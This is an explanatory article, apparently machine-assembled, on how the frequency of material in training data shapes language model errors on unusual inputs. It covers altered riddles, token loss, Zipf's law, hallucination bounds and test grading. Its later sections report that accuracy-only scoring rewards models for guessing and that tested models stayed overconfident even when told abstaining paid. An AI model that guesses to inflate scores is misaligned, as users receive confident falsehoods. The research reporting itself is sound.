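# How training-data frequency shapes language model errors on unusual inputs

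## What training frequency is and what counts as an unusual input

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text. When a question closely resembles a well-known one, a model sometimes gives the well-known answer even though a changed detail has made it wrong. In one old riddle, for example, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday, but a model may still answer that Friday is the horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) use this pair of riddles in *The Riddle Riddle* to illustrate an error they found in nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all run without extended reasoning.

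A possible cause is that the original riddle appears on many web pages and the altered one on hardly any. Training frequency is the number of times that a word, fact, question type or task occurs in the text on which developers trained a model. An unusual input contains rare material, asks for a rare task, or departs in a decisive detail from a common input. The familiar answer is the one that is right for the common version. ("Frequency" here always means a count; the literature on spectral bias uses the same word for how fast a mathematical function oscillates, which is a different subject.)

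### How counts enter training

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words tend to be split into several. The model uses the sequence so far to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, it could give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" after "The food was" (*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, 2020). To write a reply, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process.

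During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token at each position in a huge body of text, and a procedure then adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce a penalty called the loss. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is close to 0 when p is near 1 and grows large as p approaches 0.

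Suppose that a certain context occurs 1,000 times in the training text, followed 990 times by token A and 10 times by token B. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its total loss on this context is

−990 log q − 10 log(1 − q).

The total loss is smallest where 990/q equals 10/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.99. With natural logarithms, the loss is then about 56. At q = 0.9 it is 127, and at q = 0.999 it is 70, because the ten occurrences of B then add much more to the loss. If a model gave A a probability of exactly 1, its loss would become infinite the first time B appeared. Minimising the loss therefore pushes predictions towards the proportions in the text, and here the best prediction is 99% A.

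For any context, the loss is likewise lowest when each token's predicted probability equals the number of times that token follows the context, divided by the number of times the context occurs. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared these ratios with the predictions of the Pythia models, a family of research models from 2023 with 70 million to 12 billion weights, public training text and no post-training. Because almost any long string occurs only once in such a corpus, Izzo drew equal numbers of strings from several bands of length and frequency. For 20% of this sample, the predictions matched the ratios almost perfectly. The 12-billion-weight model did best on long, highly repetitive strings such as templates and program code; the median string occurred about 22,000 times in the corpus in the best-matched tenth of the sample,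 compared with twice in the worst-matched tenth.

Most of those poor matches are still sensible predictions. A string that occurs twice has at most two recorded continuations, so a model that reasonably spreads its probability over many plausible ones will not match the counts. Izzo found that where the models departed furthest from the counts, they tended to be uncertain rather than confident in one wrong token. Any claim that rarity always leads to confident error has to be reconciled with that result, although it concerns the next token in running text and provides little direct evidence about answers to questions. He also found an exception to the benefit of frequency. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-weight model's fit was worst for those that many different tokens can follow.

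If the exact wording of the altered riddle never occurs in training, both counts in the formula are zero and the ratio is undefined. The model has to generalise from similar contexts, and the closest by far is the original riddle. We can't tell from the counts whether the model will then give the changed day its proper weight.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on a family of openly documented models, describes three stages of post-training: fine-tuning on example replies, tuning on preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning. The stages reward different things, as shown by the settings that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists for the earlier OLMo 2. Fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it only to the assistant's words, so how often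 something appears in the training data matters there just as it does in pretraining. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies. Reinforcement learning rewards replies that pass an automatic check, so a rare answer can be rewarded if it is correct.

Post-training also uses far less data than pretraining. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model saw 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, while post-training for the whole family used 45 billion, less than 1% as many. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjecture from this kind of imbalance that next-word prediction shapes a model more than later tuning does. Their conjecture is a reasonable starting point, but token counts are a rough guide to influence. Post-training comes last and can reward correct answers directly,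 so a result from a base model may not hold for the assistant built on it.

### The skew of language

Counts matter more because some things occur far more often than others in language. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Based on the count for "the", the law predicts about 35,000 for "of", which is close, and 23,300 for "and", which is rather low.

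Zipf's law is an approximation, and its exact form is disputed. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 books from Project Gutenberg and found that one of them fits over 40% of the texts. Word frequencies are certainly skewed, however. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* reports that 0.3% of distinct English words make up half of all the words in running text.

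Researchers who study word frequency often use the Zipf scale, named after Zipf's law. *SUBTLEX-UK* (van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues, 2014) defines a word's Zipf value as the base-10 logarithm of its frequency per billion words. Each point on the scale is a tenfold difference in frequency, and a value of 3 means about one occurrence per million words. The paper's word counts come from the subtitles of British television programmes, which total about 201 million words.

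| Zipf value | Occurrences per million words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | antifungal, harelip |
| 2 | 0.1 | doorkeeper, sunshade |
| 3 | 1 | beanstalk, dumpling |
| 4 | 10 | dirt, muffin |
| 5 | 100 | bedroom, drive |
| 6 | 1,000 | day, work |
| 7 | 10,000 | and, the |

About 80% of the distinct words in the subtitles fall below 3. Most of the vocabulary is therefore rare, even though most of the words on any page are common.

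A word that people rarely see may still appear many times in a language model's training data. A word with a Zipf value of 1 occurs once in 100 million words, so several trillion tokens of text with similar proportions would contain it tens of thousands of times, far more than any person encounters it in a lifetime. Individual facts and exact questions can be much rarer. The birthday of a minor official may be a singleton, a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data, and a newly altered riddle may not occur at all.

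Zipf values also come from a reference corpus, not from the training text of the model being tested. A word that is rare on television, for example, can be common in computer code. White and Arase (2026) acknowledge this limit in *FreqBLiMP*, which uses the scale to build test sentences from common and rare words.

### Three kinds of unusual input

Some inputs are unusual because of what they are about. A request for a head of state's birth date has the same form as a request for a little-known local politician's, but the training text may contain the first date thousands of times and the second only once. Obscure people are the standard example of such rare material, which also includes uncommon words.

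A rare task can involve ordinary material. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "how are you" becomes "ubj ner lbh", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "jqy ctg aqw". Someone who understood the procedure could apply either shift. People in online forums use the shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and McCoy and colleagues estimate that it is about 60 times as common in Internet text as the shift of 2.

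The altered cowboy riddle has neither feature, since its words are common and a child can do the arithmetic. It is a near-copy of a common input, with one unusual detail in an otherwise familiar pattern (a regularity frequent enough in training that the model completes it readily). Near-copies differ from the other cases because the model has already learned a complete, fluent answer that is wrong for the altered version. A model asked about an obscure politician may have no stored date to fall back on, but the memorized answer to the cowboy riddle fits almost every word of the altered question.

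Real inputs can combine these features, as when someone alters a detail in a little-known legal problem. Distinguishing them is still useful because they need different remedies. Adding the missing date to the prompt would help with the politician, but the altered riddle already contains everything needed to answer it.

Training frequency is how often something appears in the training data, so repetition within a prompt does not change it. Training changes the model's weights, and the change persists across conversations, whereas a prompt affects only the output that follows it. If a user invents a name and types it twenty times, its training frequency is still zero. The prompt and the training data can also conflict, as when a user writes that a country has just moved its capital but thousands of training documents name the old one.

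### Prior, confidence, calibration and priming

A prior is how probable an answer is before the details of the present input are taken into account. In the earlier example, anyone who knows only the counts should hold a prior of 99% for A. The details then count for or against it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining the two, states that the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

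P(input | output) × P(output),

where the second factor is the prior. With a prior of 99 to 1 for A, a detail has to favour B by more than 99 to 1 before B becomes the better answer. Researchers often express such comparisons in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, which is zero when both answers are equally likely. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to predict how models behave, and they do not claim that a model carries out this calculation internally.

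Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its answer. For a language model, it can mean the probability computed for the answer's tokens or the certainty expressed in the reply ("definitely", "about 90% sure"), and these can differ. A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

A system can be well calibrated on average and still get every unusual input wrong. For example, if 990 of 1,000 questions of one type have the answer A and 10 have the answer B, a system that always answers A with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated across the set. But it gets all ten B questions wrong, with the same 99% confidence. To detect the problem, a tester has to score the B questions separately.

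In psychology, priming is the effect of something recently encountered on the response to what comes next. In-context priming is the corresponding effect in a language model, where earlier words in the prompt change the answer without giving a good reason to change it. For example, five trick riddles placed before a plain question about dates might push a model towards a trick answer. An instruction to treat the question as a riddle, or a new fact about the cowboy's horse, would not count as priming, because either would be a good reason to change the answer.

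### What would show that frequency causes an error

Rare inputs are often hard for other reasons too, so a wrong answer on one is weak evidence that rarity caused the error. A better test compares a common and a rare version of a task that require the same work, such as the cipher shifts of 13 and 2. These two shifts are not perfectly matched, because a shift of 13 is its own inverse and so encoding and decoding are the same operation, but this difference seems small compared with the sixtyfold gap in frequency. For questions, the equivalent is a matched pair, meaning two test items that differ only in the detail that changes the correct answer.

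Ambiguity is hard to remove from altered riddles. For example, a cowboy who leaves on Monday could still own a horse named Friday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answer to each item, but while scoring they found that some altered riddles also allow an inventive answer that is logically sound. They therefore report results under both a strict and a permissive scheme. If an effect vanished under permissive scoring, it would be due to the questions rather than training frequency.

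Tokenizers also usually split rare words into more tokens, which could make those words harder to spell, count or encode regardless of their frequency. McCoy and colleagues controlled for this by replacing words only with others that had the same number of letters and tokens. They also tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on spelling 1,000 words, and the models scored 99.8% and 99.9%. But every word in that test was a single token, so matching letter and token counts is the stronger safeguard.

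A model can give a sentence a low probability without making an error. When White and Arase replaced common words with rare ones, open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families gave the sentences much lower probabilities. But the base models' accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical version was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with the rarest words than with the most common ones.

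After controlling for these alternatives, researchers can examine which wrong answers a model gives. Errors caused by frequency should lean towards the familiar answer, and lean more as the gap between the two counts grows, whereas errors on a task that is merely difficult should scatter. The most direct test is to train two copies of the same model on text that differs only in how often a fact or task occurs, then compare their errors. Few groups can do this at the scale of a commercial system, and developers of such systems seldom publish the training text. For the strongest models, researchers therefore mostly rely on matched pairs and on counts from public web text as a stand-in.

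## What theory predicts about rare inputs

Theory gives three reasons to expect errors on rare inputs. A network may fail to distinguish a rare context from a common one, it may distinguish them but give the difference too little weight, or it may lack a fact that never appeared in its training text. In the first two cases, it should give the usual answer for the common context. In the third, its guesses should vary from one attempt to the next, so whether the wrong answers vary is some evidence of their cause.

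### Pooling a rare context with a common one

Suppose that two contexts differ in one detail, and that token A always follows the common context and token B always follows the rare one. A network that distinguishes them can predict every token with certainty and reach a loss of zero. A network that pools them makes the same prediction in both, and its best prediction again matches the overall proportions. If the rare context makes up 1% of cases, the average loss is then

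−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 nats.

Telling the contexts apart would reduce the loss by 0.056 nats per case (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Until the network learns to do so, it gives A a probability of 99% in the rare context, where A is always wrong.

If the rare context makes up only 1 case in 100,000, the same calculation gives

−0.99999 ln 0.99999 − 0.00001 ln 0.00001 ≈ 0.000010 + 0.000115 = 0.000125 nats.

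For a small share ε, the saving is roughly ε(1 + ln(1/ε)). The logarithm grows too slowly as ε shrinks to make up for the smaller share, so the saving for a context that is 1,000 times rarer is about 450 times smaller. These figures are averages over the two contexts alone. If the pair accounts for one in a million of all the predictions in training, the saving for the rarer context is about a ten-billionth of a nat per token. Training adjusts one set of weights to reduce the loss everywhere, and many other distinctions reduce it more, so a network of limited size or training time may never learn this one.

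*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses trigram models, which dominated the field in the 1980s and 1990s, as an example of models that must pool different inputs. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. The paper gives two sentence openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same predictions after each, even though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half of the time. If 99% of the sentences began with "She", a trigram model that matched these frequencies would complete 99% of the "He" sentences with "her mind".

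Modern models can use thousands of earlier words, so nothing in their design forces them to pool contexts like these. Training also always rewards distinguishing them at least slightly, and a detail that matters little in one context may matter a lot in another. The decisive word in the altered cowboy riddle is "Monday". A network that ignored the days of the week would do badly on timetables, diaries and news reports, so training should lead it to represent the day, even if it then fails to use it in the riddle. Pooling is a more plausible explanation when the distinguishing detail is useful almost nowhere else.

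### Weighing a detail against a strong prior

A network can also register the unusual detail and still give the familiar answer. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the input is under one output than under another. Suppose that the prior favours a common output by 1,000 to 1, while the input favours a rare output by 20 to 1. The common output still wins by 1,000/20, or 50 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. In log-odds, the prior contributes 6.9 in favour of the common output, the input takes away 3.0, and 3.9 remain.

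A sound method can ignore the evidence of the input and still do well on average. For example, among 100,000 common cases and 100 rare ones, a detail found in 4% of the common cases and 80% of the rare ones occurs in 4,000 common cases and 80 rare ones. A system that always gives the common output when it meets the detail is right in 4,000 of these 4,080 cases, or 98%, and no rule that relies on this detail alone can do better. But it is wrong in all 80 rare cases that contain the detail, with 98% confidence each time.

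The average depends on common cases outnumbering rare ones by 1,000 to 1. If a test set has equal numbers of each, the prior odds are even, and the detail makes the rare output 20 times as probable as the common one. A system that kept its old prior would be wrong on about 95% of the cases that contain the detail. Something similar may happen outside tests if people tend to consult a model about cases that seem odd to them.

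When the detail is ambiguous, an ideal reasoner would make the same errors. In the altered riddle, a departure on Monday removes the ambiguity unless the reader insists on an inventive solution, so the likelihood ratio should be large enough to outweigh a prior of 1,000 to 1. The prior can dominate only if the network gives this detail too little weight, perhaps by treating "Monday" as a mistake in retelling the riddle. That assumption might work well for predicting web text, because a page that misquotes a famous riddle probably goes on to give the famous solution, and pretraining rewards predicting the text on the page, whether or not it is true. Bayes' rule alone is therefore not enough to predict how often a model will err on altered questions. We also need experiments to measure how much weight the model gives to the changed detail.

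### Three predictions from the training objective

McCoy and colleagues use a similar argument to predict which inputs will be hard. They borrow cognitive science's method of explaining a system's abilities by the problem it developed to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. A language model's problem is to predict the next word of Internet text. McCoy and colleagues use this to make three predictions, which concern the probability of the task, of the output and of the input.

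Task probability is the chance that a randomly selected piece of text illustrates a given task. It determines how many examples of the task appear in the training data, and neural networks generally do better on tasks with more examples. A model should therefore do worse on the rarer of two tasks even if they are equally complex. This prediction is based on general experience with neural networks, not on a theorem. It also assumes that training on one task helps only a little with the other. If a model could learn every cipher shift from examples of a shift of 13, its accuracy would not depend on how common each shift was.

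Under Bayes' rule, a model should choose the output that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). In a deterministic task such as decoding a cipher, only one output is compatible with the input, so P(input | output) is zero for every other candidate and the prior P(output) should make no difference. But a trained network probably won't have estimated these likelihoods perfectly. Suppose it gives the coded input a likelihood of 0.9 under the correct word and 0.01 under a similar wrong word, where the true value is zero. If the wrong word is 1,000 times as common, its product is about 11 times as large, so the model chooses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore expect models to do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

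Input probability has a less direct effect, because improbable strings tend to occur less often in the training text and a model may capture information about rare strings less reliably. For example, if the training text includes some text in cipher, it is more likely to contain the coded form of "time" than that of "emit", although the two words have the same letters.

McCoy and colleagues expect input probability to matter less than output probability. An unfamiliar input causes trouble only if the task depends on something that models learn mainly from experience with that particular input, which they think happens only occasionally. Output probability matters in those cases too, and also whenever the model is at all uncertain about the answer, which is common because neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. The formula also supports this expectation, because the input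 is fixed, so P(input) is the same for every candidate answer and doesn't affect how they rank.

McCoy and colleagues predict that some tasks are harder than others for language models, but not how large the differences will be. They do not claim that models are incapable of the harder tasks. They analysed only next-word prediction and left later tuning for future work. They also acknowledge that explaining a system by its goal can mislead, as biologists have found with some explanations of animal traits. Their tests of the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly with simple prompts, supported all three predictions.

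### Facts that appear once or never

A model cannot work out a minor official's birthday from the wording of a question if the date never appeared in its training text. Theorists use the Good-Turing estimate to gauge how common such gaps are. Alan Turing came up with the idea, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It uses the facts that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the total probability of all the facts that are missing from it.

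Suppose that, in a sample of ten sentences that each give someone's birthday, four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three local officials have one each. The officials' sentences are singletons, meaning that their subjects appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next such sentence will be about someone new is 3/10. The reasoning is that if each sentence is set aside in turn, its subject is missing from the other nine in three cases out of ten. Ten sentences are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows.

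Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this estimate to set a minimum rate of hallucination, the usual term for a plausible falsehood that a model produces. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ over the choice of facts and training text, any training method produces a model for which

hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3e<sup>−s</sup>/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n).

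Here n is the number of training documents, and MF is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by n. The term s measures how heavily falsehoods outnumber facts: there are at most e<sup>−s</sup> facts for every possible falsehood. Mis is the model's miscalibration. It is calculated by grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities and averaging the true probabilities within each group. Mis is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between these averages and the model's probabilities. At 99% certainty, where γ = 0.01, the last two terms are at most 300 × (facts/possible falsehoods) and 7/√n.

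The result assumes a simplified world. Each document is an independent draw that contains at most one fact and no errors, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, so given the training text, every unobserved statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about who ate what, when, where and why, such as a tuna sandwich someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. A calibrated model must produce such statements, including new ones, about as often as they occur in real text. Nothing in the training text separates the new truths from the far more numerous falsehoods, so nearly all of the model's new statements are false. If half of such posts occur exactly once in the training text, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the posts of this kind that it writes.

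Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to cover prompts and the reply "I don't know". In their model, the training text consists of N independent pairs of a prompt and a reply. Each prompt c has one correct answer, which nature picks uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other prompt. The training text contains either that answer or "I don't know", which also counts as valid, and E<sub>c</sub> is the set of wrong answers. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. Then, with probability at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

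err ≥ sr − 2/min|E<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where err is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a prompt from the same distribution, and the minimum is over all prompts. The last term, δ, is another measure of miscalibration. It looks at replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|E<sub>c</sub>|, and takes the difference between the shares of such replies in the model's output and in real text. The bound is nearly as high as it could be, because there is an efficient method that produces a calibrated model (δ = 0) for which, again with probability at least 99%,

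err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E<sub>c</sub>| + 1) + 13/√N.

For birthdays, each prompt has 364 wrong answers. If N is 100 million, the singleton rate is 20% and calibration is perfect, the lower bound is about 18.0%, and the efficient method errs at most 20.1% of the time. With N at one million, the lower bound drops to 7.7%. The common summary that the error rate is at least the singleton rate therefore holds only for very large samples.

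The theorem does not imply that models fail on facts they have seen once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, retains the efficient method, which memorises every answer in the training text, including the singletons. All the method's errors come from prompts whose answers it has never seen, and the singletons are used only to estimate how common those prompts are. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not people, so it is 30% in the sample of ten sentences, although three of the five people are singletons.

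The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats answers missing from the training text as if they were picked at random after training, since training can't depend on them. Whatever the model has learned, each possible answer to an unseen prompt is then equally likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues then derive an error rate by treating the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. On a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, the classifier can do no better than chance for unseen facts, and the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

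This argument predicts many wrong answers, but it doesn't predict that a model will favor one familiar answer. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would give each of the 365 dates a low probability. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Three attempts are only anecdotal evidence, but we would expect such varied answers from a missing fact, not from pooling.

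### Objections to the singleton argument

The bounds subtract miscalibration, so they set no minimum hallucination rate for a model that is poorly calibrated in the relevant sense. They therefore don't prove that hallucinations are inevitable, although several writers have argued this and the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper seems to suggest it. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the research, also explains that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

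The bounds are fairly informative for base models because pretraining encourages calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the loss changes as one scales the model's high probabilities up or down together. If δ is not zero, training could still reduce the loss by rescaling those probabilities. Post-training can undo this calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

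Kalai and Vempala give three reasons to expect some facts to appear only once, even in a corpus that covers much of the web. Developers work hard to remove duplicates from their training text. In skewed distributions like Zipf's law, a constant share of items often appears just once however large the sample grows. Minutes of public meetings also contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. These reasons are plausible, but they do not provide a measured rate of such facts for any commercial model. Miao and Kearns have since tested the predicted relationship between these facts and model errors, and Kalai and colleagues report that the tests largely support it.

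Language models have often invented references to books and articles, although most publications appear several times on the web, in journal listings, on authors' pages and in other papers. The singleton rate should therefore be low, so the theorem gives little reason to expect errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute these hallucinations to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a lower bound on errors, but it means that the singleton rate does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

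Other researchers attribute errors to producing text one token at a time, which can commit a model to an opening that has no true continuation. Kalai and Vempala respond that the probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training on tokens and training on documents have the same objective. They say limits on computation might still make the token-by-token method worse in practice.

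### Grading and the incentive to guess

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Abstaining is never the best choice under this scheme, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Since developers select models partly by their scores, they favour models that guess.

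Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit. Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, an error costs three points and the birthday guess becomes a very bad bet.

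The 2026 version includes some evidence that the choice of score matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The later GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

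In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested four reasoning models at their default settings. They had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. The table shows accuracy and net score with and without this check. The net score is calculated by subtracting one point for each error. The researchers did not mention the scoring in the questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
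|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For all four models, the check lowered accuracy and raised the net score, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. In another test, the models were told they would get 75% or 90% of a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of three or nine points per error. Without the check, all four models scored lower than they would have by never answering, so they were overconfident even when the prompt stated the reward for abstaining.

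These experiments show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but neither tested whether a model guesses less when the grading used during its development changes. The claim that grading preserves hallucinations is therefore still an inference, though a reasonable one. Kalai and colleagues concede that the proposed remedy makes tests less like ordinary use, because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. They also argue that search tools and larger models will not raise accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. Scoring by accuracy will continue to reward guesses on those questions.

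### Where the arguments do not apply

Kalai and Vempala's bounds and those of Kalai and colleagues apply to arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only from training text that contains them. Kalai and Vempala state that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because it can learn the rule from other examples. Many facts are partly arbitrary and partly systematic. For example, if many people ate the same lunch in the same place every day, a model could learn their habits and would make up less.

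The bounds also don't cover the altered cowboy riddle, because its answer follows from the prompt. Kalai and Vempala consider the related task of summarising a supplied document and find no clear statistical argument that errors must occur, because a system could check its output against the source. Kalai and colleagues discuss unusual versions of familiar questions separately, as examples of distribution shift, a difference between the training text and the inputs a model later receives. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They list distribution shift as a possible cause of error but prove nothing about how often it occurs.

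Abstaining avoids the errors that the bounds describe, but it offers less protection against a strong prior. A model that gives the familiar answer a probability of 98% would pass any confidence threshold below that, so it would answer an altered question wrongly even with severe penalties for errors. Correcting such a model requires improving how it uses the changed detail.

Rarity need not cause errors when a task follows a rule. A network that has learned to shift letters by whatever number the prompt specifies can apply a shift of 2 as well as a shift of 13, even if it has seen few examples of a shift of 2. Kalai and colleagues give a comparable example from letter counting. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word, checked each letter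 and correctly answered one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, R1 succeeded because it carried out the counting procedure, not because it had seen the question more often.

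## Studies that count how often facts occur in training data

If rarity causes errors, accuracy should rise with training frequency. Researchers test this by estimating how often names, numbers or topics occur in a model's training text, asking the model about them, and comparing its accuracy across frequencies. This is easiest for open models trained on public text such as the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of mostly English documents. For commercial models, whose training text is not public, researchers use a proxy, such as Wikipedia page views or an article's citation count.

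Many studies use entity linking, in which software matches each name in a document to a Wikipedia entry. Searching for the text of a name is often not enough, because "Florence" can be a city or a person, and one person can have several names. Counts from entity linking are very uneven. In the 3.6-billion-token corpus of *LMEnt* (2025), about 4.3 million entities have at least one hyperlink pointing to them. Three-quarters of those have ten links or fewer, and only 0.3% have more than 1,000.

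### Early results on numbers and names

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) counted how often whole numbers occur in the Pile, the training data for the three open models it tested on arithmetic. With two solved examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, got 36% of multiplication questions right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent 10% than when it was among the least frequent 10%. On addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile.

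Common numbers may also be easier to work with. For example, 10, 20 and 50 are both common and easy to multiply by, which would produce part of the gap even if frequency had no effect on the model. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. They also found that the gap disappeared on a task with a very simple rule, converting decades to years by adding a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J-6B was 99.6% accurate on this task whatever the number.

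In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions about people and places and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the open model BLOOM-176B (2022) correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

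These counts are only approximate. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents, and 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Counting both names was still important, because among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of mentions of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. A famous subject therefore seems to help mainly because its facts are repeated more often.

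Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often it appears in training data. They tested ten models released in 2021 and 2022 on PopQA, their set of about 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, open models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 scored only 19%. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects.

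Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models also did better on rare facts, but that accuracy improved slowly with size. They extended their trend line for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction instead gives 10<sup>15</sup> as an example, and such a long extrapolation is unreliable.

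### A formula for model size and topic frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most common topic, energy, had 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, and the rarest, preventing school dropout in rural areas, had 32. The models produced 8,913 references.

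An automatic service called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with published records. It gave the reference an authenticity score from 0 to 1, which matching fields raised and contradicted fields lowered. A language model separately scored the reference's relevance to the topic. Smith and colleagues multiplied the two scores to get a measure they called "quality".

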